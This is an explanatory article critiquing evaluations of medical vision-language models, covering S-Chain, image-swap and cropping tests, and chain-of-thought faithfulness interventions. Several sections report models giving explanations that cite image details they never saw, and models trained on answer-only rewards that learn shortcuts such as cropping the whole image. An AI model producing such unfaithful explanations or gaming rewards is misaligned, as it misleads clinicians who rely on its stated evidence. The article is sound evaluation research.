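The 99% figure makes this explanation more likely, because dementia is mainly a clinical diagnosis and even a perfect description of one slice shouldn't identify it almost every time. On *TriFuse-AD*, a small benchmark that also uses OASIS scans, none of the MRI-only networks beat a standard model that used a table of patient data. The benchmark's own model combined scans with patient data and had an F1 of only 0.488 for three stages of cognitive decline. Its stages and patients differ from S-Chain's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but 99% from a brief note is still suspiciously high. The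 doctors may have known the diagnosis when they wrote the notes, or the consensus rule may have left mostly textbook cases.

Replacing the scan with a blank image would show whether the model needs the scan once it has the description, but not which explanation is right, since an accurate list of findings could also make the scan redundant. Rewording the descriptions while keeping the findings the same would be more useful. If accuracy fell sharply, the model must have been relying on stock phrases. New notes from doctors who didn't know the diagnosis would show whether the original notes revealed it. None of these tests would show whether the model relies on the descriptions it writes itself. Testing that would require altering the model's own reasoning.

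#### Wrong boxes beat no boxes

In the training experiments, accuracy was 44.4% without boxes, 55.4% with boxes from other images and 60.4% with the correct boxes. So 11 of the 16 points gained don't depend on the boxes matching the image, although Le-Duc and colleagues take the experiments as evidence that accurate boxes play a critical role.

Shuffled boxes may not be completely wrong, because slices cut in the same direction look alike and a box from one could cover relevant tissue in another. The model trained on the doctors' descriptions and the diagnosis, but without boxes, did 5 points worse than the one trained on the diagnosis alone. This is harder to explain, because the descriptions should have helped if a correct diagnosis depends mainly on good descriptions. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of the gap.

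Le-Duc and colleagues also tried to tie the descriptions more closely to the image. During training, they added one penalty that pulls the model's internal representation of its description towards that of the boxed region and away from the rest of the slice, and a second that pushes apart the representations of descriptions for different diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5%. They added both penalties together, so the gain doesn't show that the link to the region helped. Separating the diagnoses more clearly might improve accuracy by itself.

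### Nine patients

That gain of 2.1 points is about 32 slices. The nine test patients average 171 slices each, so the whole gain could come from about a fifth of one patient's slices. The gap of 4 to 5 points between the doctors' rationales and GPT-4.1's is 62 to 77 slices, less than half of one patient's.

Slices from one patient aren't independent. They show the same brain, neighbouring slices look almost identical, and they presumably share a diagnosis, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get many wrong. ExGra-Med's accuracy is 60.4%, and treating all 1,542 slices as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 63%, which is much too narrow.

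A patient-level interval treats each patient as one observation. Suppose the model's accuracy on the nine patients was 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 14%. These figures are invented, but their average is also 60.4%. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Find the standard deviation of the nine accuracies, which is 28.9 points.
2. Divide it by the square root of the number of patients, √9 = 3, to get a standard error of 9.6 points.
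3. Multiply the standard error by 2.31, the value for a 95% interval with nine observations, to get a margin of 22 points.

The interval then runs from 38% to 83%. It would be narrower if the model did about equally well on every patient, but the published average doesn't show whether it did.

Comparing two models is easier, because both are tested on the same patients and a difficult patient tends to lower both scores. The evaluator can calculate the difference in accuracy for each patient, then an interval from the nine differences. A rougher check is to count the patients on which each model scores higher. If two models were equally good and there were no ties, one of them would score higher on at least eight of the nine patients only about 4% of the time, but on at least seven about 18% of the time. An average gain of 4 points would therefore be good evidence of a better model if it appeared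 in every patient, but not if it came from two.

Some of S-Chain's other results also need this check. When Le-Duc and colleagues added retrieved medical text to training on the doctors' four steps, ExGra-Med's accuracy rose by 4.4 points and MedGemma's fell by 2.7. The two models may differ in how well they use such text, but one or two patients could also produce differences of this size.

A patient-level interval for a single trained model leaves out the random variation from training. *TriFuse-AD* trained and tested each model 15 times, splitting the data by patient in different ways. Its own model's F1 averaged 0.488 with a spread of 0.066, or 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than the gap between training on the doctors' rationales and training on GPT-4.1's.

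S-Chain covers one disease in one collection of scans, so adding patients from the same source would narrow the intervals but would not make the results apply more widely. Le-Duc and colleagues acknowledge the limited diagnostic coverage. They also say that S-Chain's fixed sequence of steps is simpler than real clinical work, in which a doctor might go back to the scan after forming a first impression.

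### Counting answers and evidence together

Even with thousands of patients, separate averages would not show whether the correct diagnoses came with correct evidence. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60 of 100 cases and finds the right region in 25. The number of cases with both could be anything from 0 to 25:

| | Both right | Only the answer right | Only the region right | Neither right |
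|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overlap possible | 25 | 35 | 0 | 40 |
| Answer and region unrelated | 15 | 45 | 10 | 30 |
| Least overlap possible | 0 | 60 | 25 | 15 |

All three rows would produce the same accuracy and localisation score. But in the first row, 35 of the 60 right answers come with the wrong region, and in the last, all 60 do. These numbers are similar to ExGra-Med's accuracy of 60.4% and mIoU of 25.3, but an mIoU of 25.3 doesn't mean the model found the region in 25% of cases.

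Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide real figures of this kind for satellite images. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* tested whether models' boxes supported their own answers. If a model answers that there are three aeroplanes, its boxes must cover exactly three. If it answers "yes" when asked whether there is a ship, its boxes must cover at least one. An object counts as covered if its centre is inside any of the boxes. This rule is loose, because one box around the whole image would cover everything.

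Two of the models had almost the same answer accuracy over all the questions, 76.9% for InternVL3-8B and 77.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On the 9,699 questions that Guo and colleagues used to test evidence, their published rates imply this breakdown:

| Model | Right answer, boxes support it | Right answer, boxes don't support it | Wrong answer, boxes match it | Wrong answer, boxes don't match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
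| InternVL3-8B | 41% | 28% | 10% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64% | 4% | 16% | 16% |

InternVL3-8B answered slightly more of these questions correctly than Qwen3-VL-8B, 69% against 68%, but its boxes failed to support about four in ten of its correct answers, compared with about one in eighteen for Qwen3-VL-8B. A user who wanted to check answers against the boxes would be much better off with Qwen3-VL-8B, an advantage that the accuracy scores don't show.

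GeoChat did worst, with boxes that failed to support 50.8% of its right answers. This may be partly because Guo and colleagues requested its answer and its boxes separately, so it drew the boxes without access to the answer. They requested both from InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B in a single request.

Other benchmarks combine the answer and the evidence into a single score for each case. *Answer with Evidence* (2026), which covers roadside traffic scenes, includes a measure that gives credit only if the answer and the boxes are both correct. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the geometric mean of an answer score and a mask score, so a right answer with an IoU of 0.25 gets √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5. A plain geometric mean would give a wrong answer 0 however good the mask was, so *VISTAQA* smooths the scores slightly to give partial success some credit. When an image has nothing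 to mark, the model gets the full evidence score only if it draws no mask, a rule that could also apply to healthy brain slices.

A single joint score is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show why a model scored low. The cause could be bad answers, bad regions or a mismatch between them, and each would need a different fix.

A correlation between the two scores isn't enough either. *UniReason-Med* (2026) reports that box IoU and answer correctness rose together across a test of medical questions, and describes this as consistent with better localisation giving better evidence. But easy cases would produce the same pattern, since a large, obvious abnormality is easier both to box and to diagnose. A doctor also can't tell from the correlation how many correct answers came with a useless box.

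It would be better to publish one row per case, as in this invented example:

| Patient | Slice | Diagnosis correct | IoU | Description correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | yes | 0.62 | yes |
| A | 85 | yes | 0.00 | yes |
| B | 91 | yes | 0.08 | no |
| B | 92 | no | 0.71 | yes |

The model got 75% of diagnoses and 75% of descriptions right, with an mIoU of 0.35, but it got the diagnosis, description and box all right on only one slice in four at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The description column should record a clinician's judgement or the result of a finding-by-finding comparison, because BLEU could penalize a description for its wording alone. With the patient column, readers can calculate the joint success rate for each patient and a confidence interval across patients. They can also change the IoU threshold to see whether one model still beats another.

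## Why right answers can come with weak evidence

In the invented table of four slices, the model diagnoses slice 91 correctly, but its box has an IoU of only 0.08 and its description is wrong. The model may have answered without using the image, or by using parts of it outside the expert's box. Its training may have rewarded correct answers regardless of the evidence. It may have extracted the right information from the slice but described it badly. The expert's box and description may also be too narrow, so that the model's evidence is better than its scores suggest. These explanations can overlap, and they need different fixes.

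### The image may not be needed

Some questions can be answered correctly without the image. A case history can point to the diagnosis, the wrong options can be easy to rule out, and guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right. The usual test is to ask the same questions with the real image, with no image and with a wrong one.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran this test on three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model from early 2025. One was the original, and the other two were trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each correct answer. Of those two, one was trained on medical questions without images and the other on questions with images. All three versions answered 400 questions, 100 from each of four medical benchmarks.

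| Model | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, plain grey image | Accuracy, image from another question | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

The models kept 77–80% of their accuracy when a grey rectangle replaced the scan. Guessing could account for most of that accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that the models answer mainly from the text. The PMC-VQA benchmark has four options per question. If the other three benchmarks consist mostly of yes/no questions, guessing would score about 44% overall, roughly the models' score without the scan.

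The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many right answers were lucky guesses. Suppose the original model could work out the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest. Then k + (1 − k) × 0.44 = 0.565, so k is about 0.22. About 60% of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, and we have no reason to expect good evidence with those.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the model trained on images ignored the image in the 60% of answers that stayed the same after the swap. This conclusion is too strong, because both images may have the same correct answer. If the correct answer is "yes" for half of all scans, even a perfect reader would give the same answer to two random scans half the time. A fairer test would use only replacement images that change the correct answer.

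The results also vary by benchmark. On PMC-VQA, the original model fell from 50% with the real image to 25% with a swapped one, so the image mattered. On PathVQA, which uses microscope images of tissue, it scored 62% with either image. The model trained on text did better on PathVQA with swapped images (65%) than with real ones (56%). But the 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points in favour of the swapped images to 5 points in favour of the real ones, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

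Zafar and colleagues also examined the stated reasoning and found that 68–74% of replies included a claim about the image that was not in the question. Of those replies, 53–61% gave the same answer after the image was swapped. They call this "hallucinated visual reasoning". The label is too strong, because an unchanged answer may be correct for both images, and they identified visual claims by searching for words such as "visible" or "mild" without checking whether the claims were true. Still, a reader would assume these replies were based on the image, and can't tell from accuracy alone whether they were.

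A follow-up by Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, reports the same accuracies for these models but describes the swapped images as the question's own image cut into patches and rearranged. One of the two descriptions is presumably wrong. The difference matters because a rearranged scan, unlike another patient's, keeps the patient's own textures and brightness.

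The follow-up also tested the models with no image. The original model scored 34.5%, 9 points lower than with a grey image, perhaps because it more often failed to give a usable answer. A paper therefore needs to specify how it removed the image.

In a further test, Zafar and colleagues replaced each image with a similar-looking one. The models lost at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks but 48 to 61 points on general ones. Medical benchmarks may depend much less on the image, but medical scans also look more alike. Some pairs in the sets of similar medical images that the follow-up used for training had a similarity of 1.00, so a few replacements may have been nearly identical to the originals.

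#### Larger models on published cases

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, in the preprint *The Illusion of Readiness*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. Topol's (2026) announcement of the journal version lists Claude 3.5, which the preprint did not test, so the published figures may differ from the preprint's. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

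The questions came from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*, and combine a short case history with one or more images. Clinicians also picked out 175 *NEJM* questions that they agreed nobody could answer without the image. The preprint gives these accuracies:

| Model | *JAMA*, with and without images | *NEJM*, with and without images | 175 image-dependent questions, with and without images |
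|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6%, 82.9% | 80.9%, 67.6% | 66.3%, 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8%, 74.9% | 80.0%, 65.0% | 67.4%, 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8%, 82.7% | 80.9%, 67.0% | 61.7%, 37.7% |

The *JAMA* results show that a high score on these questions is poor evidence that a model can read images. A model that answers from the case history isn't necessarily reasoning badly, because the history is legitimate evidence and a good doctor could often name the diagnosis from it.

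The 175 questions are more revealing because guessing would score only 20%. Without the images, GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response when the evidence is missing. The other models in the table still got nearly 40% right.

When Gu and colleagues then replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of guessing. So its earlier advantage over guessing must have come from the original set of options. It may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are public, or learned which diagnosis tends to be correct in such a list. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, presumably because unrelated options are easy to rule out. So even with the image, the model may get some answers right by eliminating the alternatives.

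In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept choosing the old answer and scored close to 0, so GPT-5 must have used the new image on about half of the questions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

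They also read some of the models' explanations. In one pattern they describe, a model chooses the correct option without receiving the image and explains the choice with visual details it can't have seen. A doctor who had the image might find those details convincing, particularly if they are typical of the disease.

#### Changing the question or the relevant region

*Localizing Before Answering* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) introduced HEAL-MedVQA, a benchmark of about 67,000 questions on chest X-rays. Its two shortcut tests use only questions that a model has correctly answered "yes", such as "Does the left lower lung have pneumonia?", and measure how often a change turns the answer into "no".

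One test changes the question by naming another disease or another part of the chest. The other takes a region from the X-ray of a patient without the disease and blends it over the same region of the original image, so a model that relied on that region should change its answer.

| Model | Answers that changed with the question | Answers that changed with the region |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 49–53% | 40–41% |
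| GPT-4o | 51–60% | 56–58% |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 73–76% | 68–70% |

GPT-4o still answered "yes" more than 40% of the time after the diseased region was removed. Some of those answers may be reasonable, because pneumonia can leave signs outside the pasted area. A visible seam could also make a model change its answer for the wrong reason. In the question test, "yes" would still be correct if the patient also had the newly named disease.

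The comparison between models isn't fair, because LLaVA-Med was trained on the benchmark's data before testing and the two commercial models were not. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The design is still useful because it shows which right answers stay right when their supposed evidence is removed.

### The marked region may not be enough

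Even when the image matters, the expert's box may not contain everything the model needs. To test this, the evaluator crops the image to the box and asks the question again. If the box contains all the relevant evidence, the model should do about as well as before, or better because there are fewer distractions.

In *Auditing Frontier Vision-Language Models for Trustworthy Medical VQA*, published in spring 2026, Chen, Shi and colleagues gave five models correct crops based on the reference boxes in SLAKE, the radiology dataset behind the localisation scores in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*. Accuracy on closed questions, which have a yes/no or single-word answer, rose by 2.5 to 5.3 points for all five models. They concluded that poor localisation was probably a main bottleneck.

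*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* is the July version of the same paper, and it reports the opposite. Cropping to the correct boxes lowered closed-question accuracy by 0.9 to 18.0 points. Several things changed between the versions:

- The July version includes newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, and corrects some model names. For example, the localisation scores listed for GLM-4.5V in the spring appear under GLM-4V-Plus in July.
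- The spring comparison covered SLAKE's whole test set of 1,061 questions, although only 62% of them used a crop. The July comparison uses 589 matched questions.
- Chen and colleagues fixed the program that had rejected boxes without square brackets.
- They reran questions to which a model had returned an empty response.

These changes happened at the same time, so the size of each one's effect is unclear. Adding questions that used the full image in both conditions should shrink the effect of cropping but not reverse it. The bracket problem should have affected only crops based on the models' own boxes, because reference crops don't need them. Each empty response counts as wrong, so empty responses could have reversed the result if they were more common with full images than with crops. In the spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 39.0% on closed questions with the full image, which is low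 enough to suggest a technical problem.

If the July result is right, a correct box can leave out something the model uses. This is unsurprising for some of the questions. The spring version cropped the image for questions about position and size as well as organs and abnormalities, and it's hard to tell where something is from a picture of that thing alone. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, and cropping to the heart removes the rest of the chest. In the MRI example, cropping to the left temporal horn would remove the right one, which a doctor might use for comparison.

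Cropping also changes more than the amount of evidence. A small crop looks unlike the model's training images, and enlarging it can blur fine detail. Chen and colleagues raised a similar concern about their spring results, noting that correct crops change more about the input than the quality of the box. So a fall in accuracy after cropping doesn't show that the model was using legitimate evidence outside the box. The altered input could have caused the fall, or the model could have been using a shortcut outside the box, such as the type of scan or a label at the edge of the image.

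#### Pointing to the region without removing the rest

In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also used SLAKE's boxes, but they kept the whole image and added the box's coordinates to the prompt. They tested two general-purpose and two medical models, each with seven or eight billion parameters.

For direct answers, the coordinates raised accuracy by 6.0 points for Qwen3-VL, 4.3 for InternVL3 and 2.1 for Lingshu, and made almost no difference for Hulu-Med. The gains were larger when the models reasoned step by step. Hulu-Med's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 72.3% and InternVL3's from 68.7% to 75.7%. Wrong boxes combined with wrong descriptions made step-by-step answers much worse, so the models were responding to the hints' content and not just to a longer prompt.

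The two studies can be reconciled if a box helps direct the model to the right place but can't replace the rest of the image. This is only a plausible reading, since the studies used different models and questions, and it fits poorly with S-Chain, where correct coordinates added only about 2 points.

As with the highlighted regions in S-Chain, the coordinates may also give away part of the answer, because a box around a lesion suggests that a lesion is present. Wu and colleagues could check this by giving models boxes of the same size on scans with no abnormality, then counting how often the models report disease.

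### Training may reward only the answer

Training that scores only the final answer does not reward a model for producing good evidence. If the reward is 1 for "mild dementia" and 0 for anything else, a model that answers "mild dementia" gets the same reward whether it examined the temporal horn, relied on general brain shrinkage or guessed. Its boxes and descriptions will then be useful as evidence only where producing them happens to help with the answer.

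In the spring version of their paper, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions and answers from three medical datasets, without boxes. On SLAKE's open questions, the model's average recall of the words in the correct answer rose from 51.2% before this training to 85.5% after it. But they tested only the model's answers, and wrote that the gain might reflect better perception, better guesses about likely answers, or both.

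The July version adds tests of localisation after three kinds of training:

| What the model learned from | Readable boxes | Correct localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | none, in 418 requests | could not be scored |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | restored | not restored |
| Answers and correct boxes | restored | restored |

The model trained on answers alone didn't return a single readable box, which is a failure of format. It may have learned to reply to everything with a short answer, and it could still have been using the right part of the scan.

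Training with shuffled boxes separates learning the box format from learning localisation. A model can learn to write four plausible numbers without learning where anything is, so the share of readable boxes does not show how accurate they are. The model learned both format and localisation only when trained on correct boxes. In a similar control in S-Chain, boxes from other images still gave higher diagnostic accuracy than no boxes. Both results are reasons to include shuffled boxes whenever a paper attributes an improvement to localisation.

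Learning to draw a correct box doesn't guarantee that the answer will depend on the boxed region. *Localizing Before Answering* gives some evidence of this. It trained LLaVA-Med to outline the relevant part of the chest before answering, and then increased the model's attention to that part. In the test that pastes healthy tissue over the region, the share of answers that changed rose only slightly, from 70% to 73% on one set of X-rays and from 68% to 70% on the other.

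Reinforcement learning on answers may also make a model better at answering without the image. In the follow-up by Zafar and colleagues, the version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on images and text scored 54.8% with no image, compared with 34.5% for the original. With the real image, it scored only 2.3 points more than the original, a difference that could be due to chance. But its advantage with a grey image was only 2.8 points, so much of the 20-point gain without an image may come from a greater willingness to answer.

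Zafar and colleagues also tried changing the reward. Their model, CORAL, receives 1 for a correct answer and another 0.5 if its answer changes when a similar image with a different label replaces the real one. A wrong answer that changes still gets 0.5, which is a weakness because it rewards the model even when it has misread the real image.

CORAL's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 56.5% for the original model. The share of questions that it got wrong with the real image but right with the disrupted one fell from 14% to 6%. Yet it gave the same answer to both images 70% of the time, up from 52%, although the reward was meant to make this less common. Some of the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks. Zafar and colleagues didn't train a version with the same data and no extra reward, so the gain in accuracy could have come from the data.

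### Perception and reasoning may come apart

A model might detect the right thing and then write something that doesn't match it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 3,000 pairs of everyday photographs, where one photograph in each pair has been edited by recolouring, removing or moving an object. The model has to compare the two pictures and explain what differs, so favouring common answers gives it little help.

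On image pairs with two to five differences, GLM-4.5V detected that the pictures differed 92.5% of the time but scored 58.3% for the faithfulness of its reasoning. GPT-4o's scores were 82.0% and 39.3%. Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying".

The faithfulness score measures how well the written reasoning matches the actual differences between the pictures, not whether that reasoning produced the answer. A simpler explanation for the gap is that noticing that two pictures differ is much easier than describing up to five differences correctly. GLM-4.5V named only 57% of the kinds of object that had changed, so it may have missed many of the differences.

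Lv and colleagues address this in the second part of the study by examining the models' attention, meaning how much weight a model gives each part of the image while it writes. They found two kinds of failure. In some cases, the model gave little weight to the area that had changed and seemed to guess. In others, it gave weight to the right area but described it wrongly, for example by naming the wrong attribute.

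They interpret the second kind as a split between perception and reasoning, in which the model makes up an explanation that overrides what it saw. But attention only shows where a model draws information from, not what it perceives there. A person can look directly at the temporal horn and still misjudge its width. Some of these cases could therefore be ordinary perception errors.

Contradictory answers provide better evidence. Lv and colleagues asked models both whether two pictures were the same and whether they were different, and counted how often the answers were incompatible. On pairs with a single difference, GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 16.5% and 37.5%. When a model contradicts itself, at least one answer must be wrong, and the wording of the question must have influenced the result. An evaluator who asked only one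 of the two questions would count some of these cases as correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the opposite pattern, contradicting itself on 23.0% of easy pairs and 12.2% of hard ones.

Lv and colleagues also developed a method that increases the model's attention to the image as it writes and limits the influence of some of its other internal processing. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score from 29.5% to 33.7%, which gives some support to their explanation, but most of the errors remained. The benchmark covers only differences between photographs, so it doesn't measure how common such failures are in medical diagnosis.

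#### Medical examples

In a medical example from the March study by Zafar and colleagues, one model's answer conflicts with its stated reasoning. The researchers asked "Is the liver normal?" but replaced the abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray. The model trained on images and text pointed out the problem and declined to give a definite answer. The model trained on text alone also correctly noted that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still described the liver as normal.

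Wu and colleagues found that asking for reasoning can also make answers worse. Across five medical benchmarks, all seven models had lower average accuracy when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The drop was 1.4 points for Grok-4-Fast, 5.1 for Gemini-3-Flash and 14.3 for Hulu-Med. On general benchmarks, step-by-step reasoning helped the one model family for which they report results.

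Their explanation is that the model first turns the scan into words, and later steps rely more on those words than on the scan. If the model misjudges the temporal horn and writes "no widening", the rest of its reasoning may lead logically to the wrong diagnosis. In support, they found that blurring or removing the image lowered accuracy more for step-by-step answers than for direct ones. This differs from the failure Lv and colleagues describe, because here the reasoning may follow the model's perception too closely.

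Hulu-Med scored 87.4% on SLAKE when it answered directly and 63.2% when it reasoned first, so it got at least 24% of the questions right directly but wrong after reasoning. On those questions, the written reasoning didn't reproduce whatever led to the direct answers. If a doctor accepted a direct answer and then asked the model to explain it, the explanation might describe reasoning that would have led the model to a different answer. The prompts also differed in format, with one asking for a single word or phrase, so the reasoning itself may not account for the whole gap.

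### The reference may leave out valid evidence

A low score can also result from an incomplete reference. A correct remark about the hippocampus scores badly if the expert described only the temporal horn, and so would a box around the hippocampus. Some of the accuracy lost in the July cropping test may also have depended on valid evidence outside the boxes, such as the width of the chest in a question about an enlarged heart.

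The rules for building a reference can also exclude valid evidence. In HEAL-MedVQA, a disease counts as present in a part of the chest only if more than half of the disease's box lies there. If 60% of the box around a patch of pneumonia is in the lower part of a lung and 40% is in the upper part, the reference has pneumonia only in the lower part. A model that correctly reports pneumonia in the upper part will be marked wrong. If the box is spread evenly across three parts, the reference has pneumonia in none of them.

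Sometimes the best evidence is outside the image. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions without images, which suggests that many of the case histories were enough for a diagnosis. A box can't represent that evidence, so a low IoU wouldn't count against an answer openly based on the history. But the stated reasoning would be unfaithful if the model answered from the history and then presented a region of the scan as its reason.

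This explanation applies only when the model has to choose its own evidence for a diagnosis. When the instruction is "Locate the liver", there is no alternative evidence to find, so a box on the wrong side of the body is wrong. For a diagnosis, an evaluator can show the model's region and description to a clinician who hasn't seen the reference, and ask whether the description is true and whether it supports the answer. If the clinician says yes to both, the low overlap reflects a different choice of evidence. That can't fully explain slice 91 in the invented table, because its description is also wrong.

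## Testing whether the answer depends on the stated evidence

A clinician who finds the model's region and description sound still doesn't know whether the model used them. To find out, an evaluator can change the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it:

1. Record the model's reasoning and its answer.
2. Change one part of the evidence, such as a cropped region or a sentence, in a way that should lead to a different answer.
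3. Keep everything else the same, including the question, the image and the rest of the reasoning.
4. Have the model generate the answer again.
5. Do the same with a control change that should make no difference.
6. Compare the answers case by case.

In the MRI example, the evaluator could change "mild widening of the left temporal horn" to "no widening of the left temporal horn", and use the paraphrase "slight enlargement of the left temporal horn" as a control. If the answer changes from "mild dementia" to "no dementia" after the first edit but not after the control, it depends on the sentence's meaning. Changing "left" to "right" would be a poor test, because mild widening on either side could support the same grade.

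In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed tests of this kind for a text-only model. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with dots. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model got 82–96% of the science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it probably needed its written steps much more for algebra.

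Each of Lanham and colleagues' tests can rule out only one particular way for the reasoning to be unfaithful, so they don't treat any single test as proof of faithfulness.

### Moving the region and changing the text

Liu and colleagues extended the method to DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two seven-billion-parameter models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. Most of the evidence comes from V* Bench, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. In one condition, Liu and colleagues replaced each zoomed crop with a crop from elsewhere in the photograph without changing the text. In the other, they kept the original crops and had GPT-4o insert errors into the text.

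| Model | Original accuracy | Change after moving the region | Change after inserting text errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0% | −1.05 points | −13.09 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4% | −1.64 points | −8.20 points |

The pattern was the same on HR-Bench, which uses even larger images. Moving the region changed each model's accuracy by less than 1 point, while errors in the text lowered it by 3 to 13 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning.

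However, the text edit was the stronger change. GPT-4o had to choose one of the wrong answer options and alter the text to match it. If a cart is green and "black" is one of the options, the edited text says that the cart is black. This gives the model a specific wrong answer, whereas a misplaced crop just fails to show the cart. A fairer comparison would use the correct crop with the cart recoloured black. The results therefore show that misplaced crops did little damage, but not that the text matters twelve times as much as the region.

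### Counting the changed outcomes

A small change in accuracy can also hide a larger number of changed answers. Suppose a model answers 200 questions before and after an evaluator moves the region:

| | Right after the move | Wrong after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the move | 165 | 5 |
| Wrong before the move | 3 | 27 |

Accuracy falls from 170 out of 200 (85%) to 168 (84%). The net loss is 1 point, but 8 outcomes changed.

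McNemar's test, which Liu and colleagues use, checks whether such a loss could be chance. It ignores the 192 questions whose outcomes stayed the same and asks whether a split of 5 to 3 would be unusual if each change were equally likely to go either way. This is like tossing a coin eight times:

1. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences of eight tosses.
2. The number with three heads or fewer is 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93.
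3. An equally uneven split could go the other way, so double this to get 186.
4. The exact p-value is 186 ÷ 256 = 0.73.

A split of 5 to 3 is therefore unremarkable. But this doesn't prove that the answers are independent of the region, for several reasons.

With only 8 changes, the test can't detect a modest effect. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 2.

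The test also measures only the balance between gains and losses. If moving the region had turned 25 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right, a quarter of all outcomes would have changed, but accuracy would be the same and the p-value would be 1.

Accuracy doesn't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another. If a patient has no dementia and the model's answer moves from "mild" to "moderate", the answer has responded to the change but is still scored as wrong. If the model switched between wrong options on 10 of the 27 questions it got wrong both times, 18 answers would have changed, not 8. An evaluator should therefore record the answers themselves as well as whether they were right.

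The control change helps interpret the number of changed answers. Suppose the evaluator also shifts each crop slightly, so that it still shows the object. If these small shifts also change 8 answers, the misplaced crops had no visible extra effect. If they change none, some answers probably depended on the region, even though the p-value for accuracy is 0.73.

Liu and colleagues' p-values are exact, so we can use them to work out the counts behind the averages. For DeepEyes on V* Bench, a net loss of 2 questions with a p-value of 0.6875 is possible only if 4 right answers became wrong and 2 wrong answers became right. The outcome therefore changed on 6 of 191 questions, so the region had little effect on whether DeepEyes was right.

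### What the crops showed, and a reward for better ones

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the crops for relevance, meaning whether they supported the model's answer. To test sufficiency, they had GPT-4o try to answer the question from the crops alone and checked whether it was right. The table includes a model they trained with a revised reward.

| Model, on V* Bench | Relevance | Sufficiency | Accuracy change after moving the region |
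|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0% | 59.4% | −1.05 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2% | 41.0% | −1.64 points |
| Trained with the revised reward | 61.3% | 75.9% | −3.66 points |

Human annotators agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's judgements on V* Bench and also ranked the newly trained model first. They gave higher relevance scores than GPT-4o did, 37% for Pixel-Reasoner and 70% for the new model, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

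DeepEyes produced much better crops than Pixel-Reasoner, yet moving them did no more damage, so relevance and sufficiency scores can't replace the intervention.

Liu and colleagues blame the usual training rewards, which encourage a model to zoom in but don't depend on what the crop shows. A model can then crop almost anywhere, work out the answer in its text and still get the full reward.

Their revised reward adds a third term to the usual ones for accuracy and format:

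reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if a judge model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Minimality is the average size of the crops across the model's eight attempts at a question, divided by their size in the current attempt, with a maximum of 2. A sufficient crop half the average size adds 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 to the reward, one twice the average size adds 0.25, and an insufficient crop adds nothing. The minimality term was needed because without it the model learned to select the entire image as its crop, and usually did so twice.

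To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model with three different rewards. Sufficiency on V* Bench was 28.8% with a reward for only accuracy and format, 7.9% with Pixel-Reasoner's reward, which encourages zooming, and 75.9% with the revised reward. This is good evidence that the reward affects the quality of the crops, although the revised reward trains the model directly on what the sufficiency score measures.

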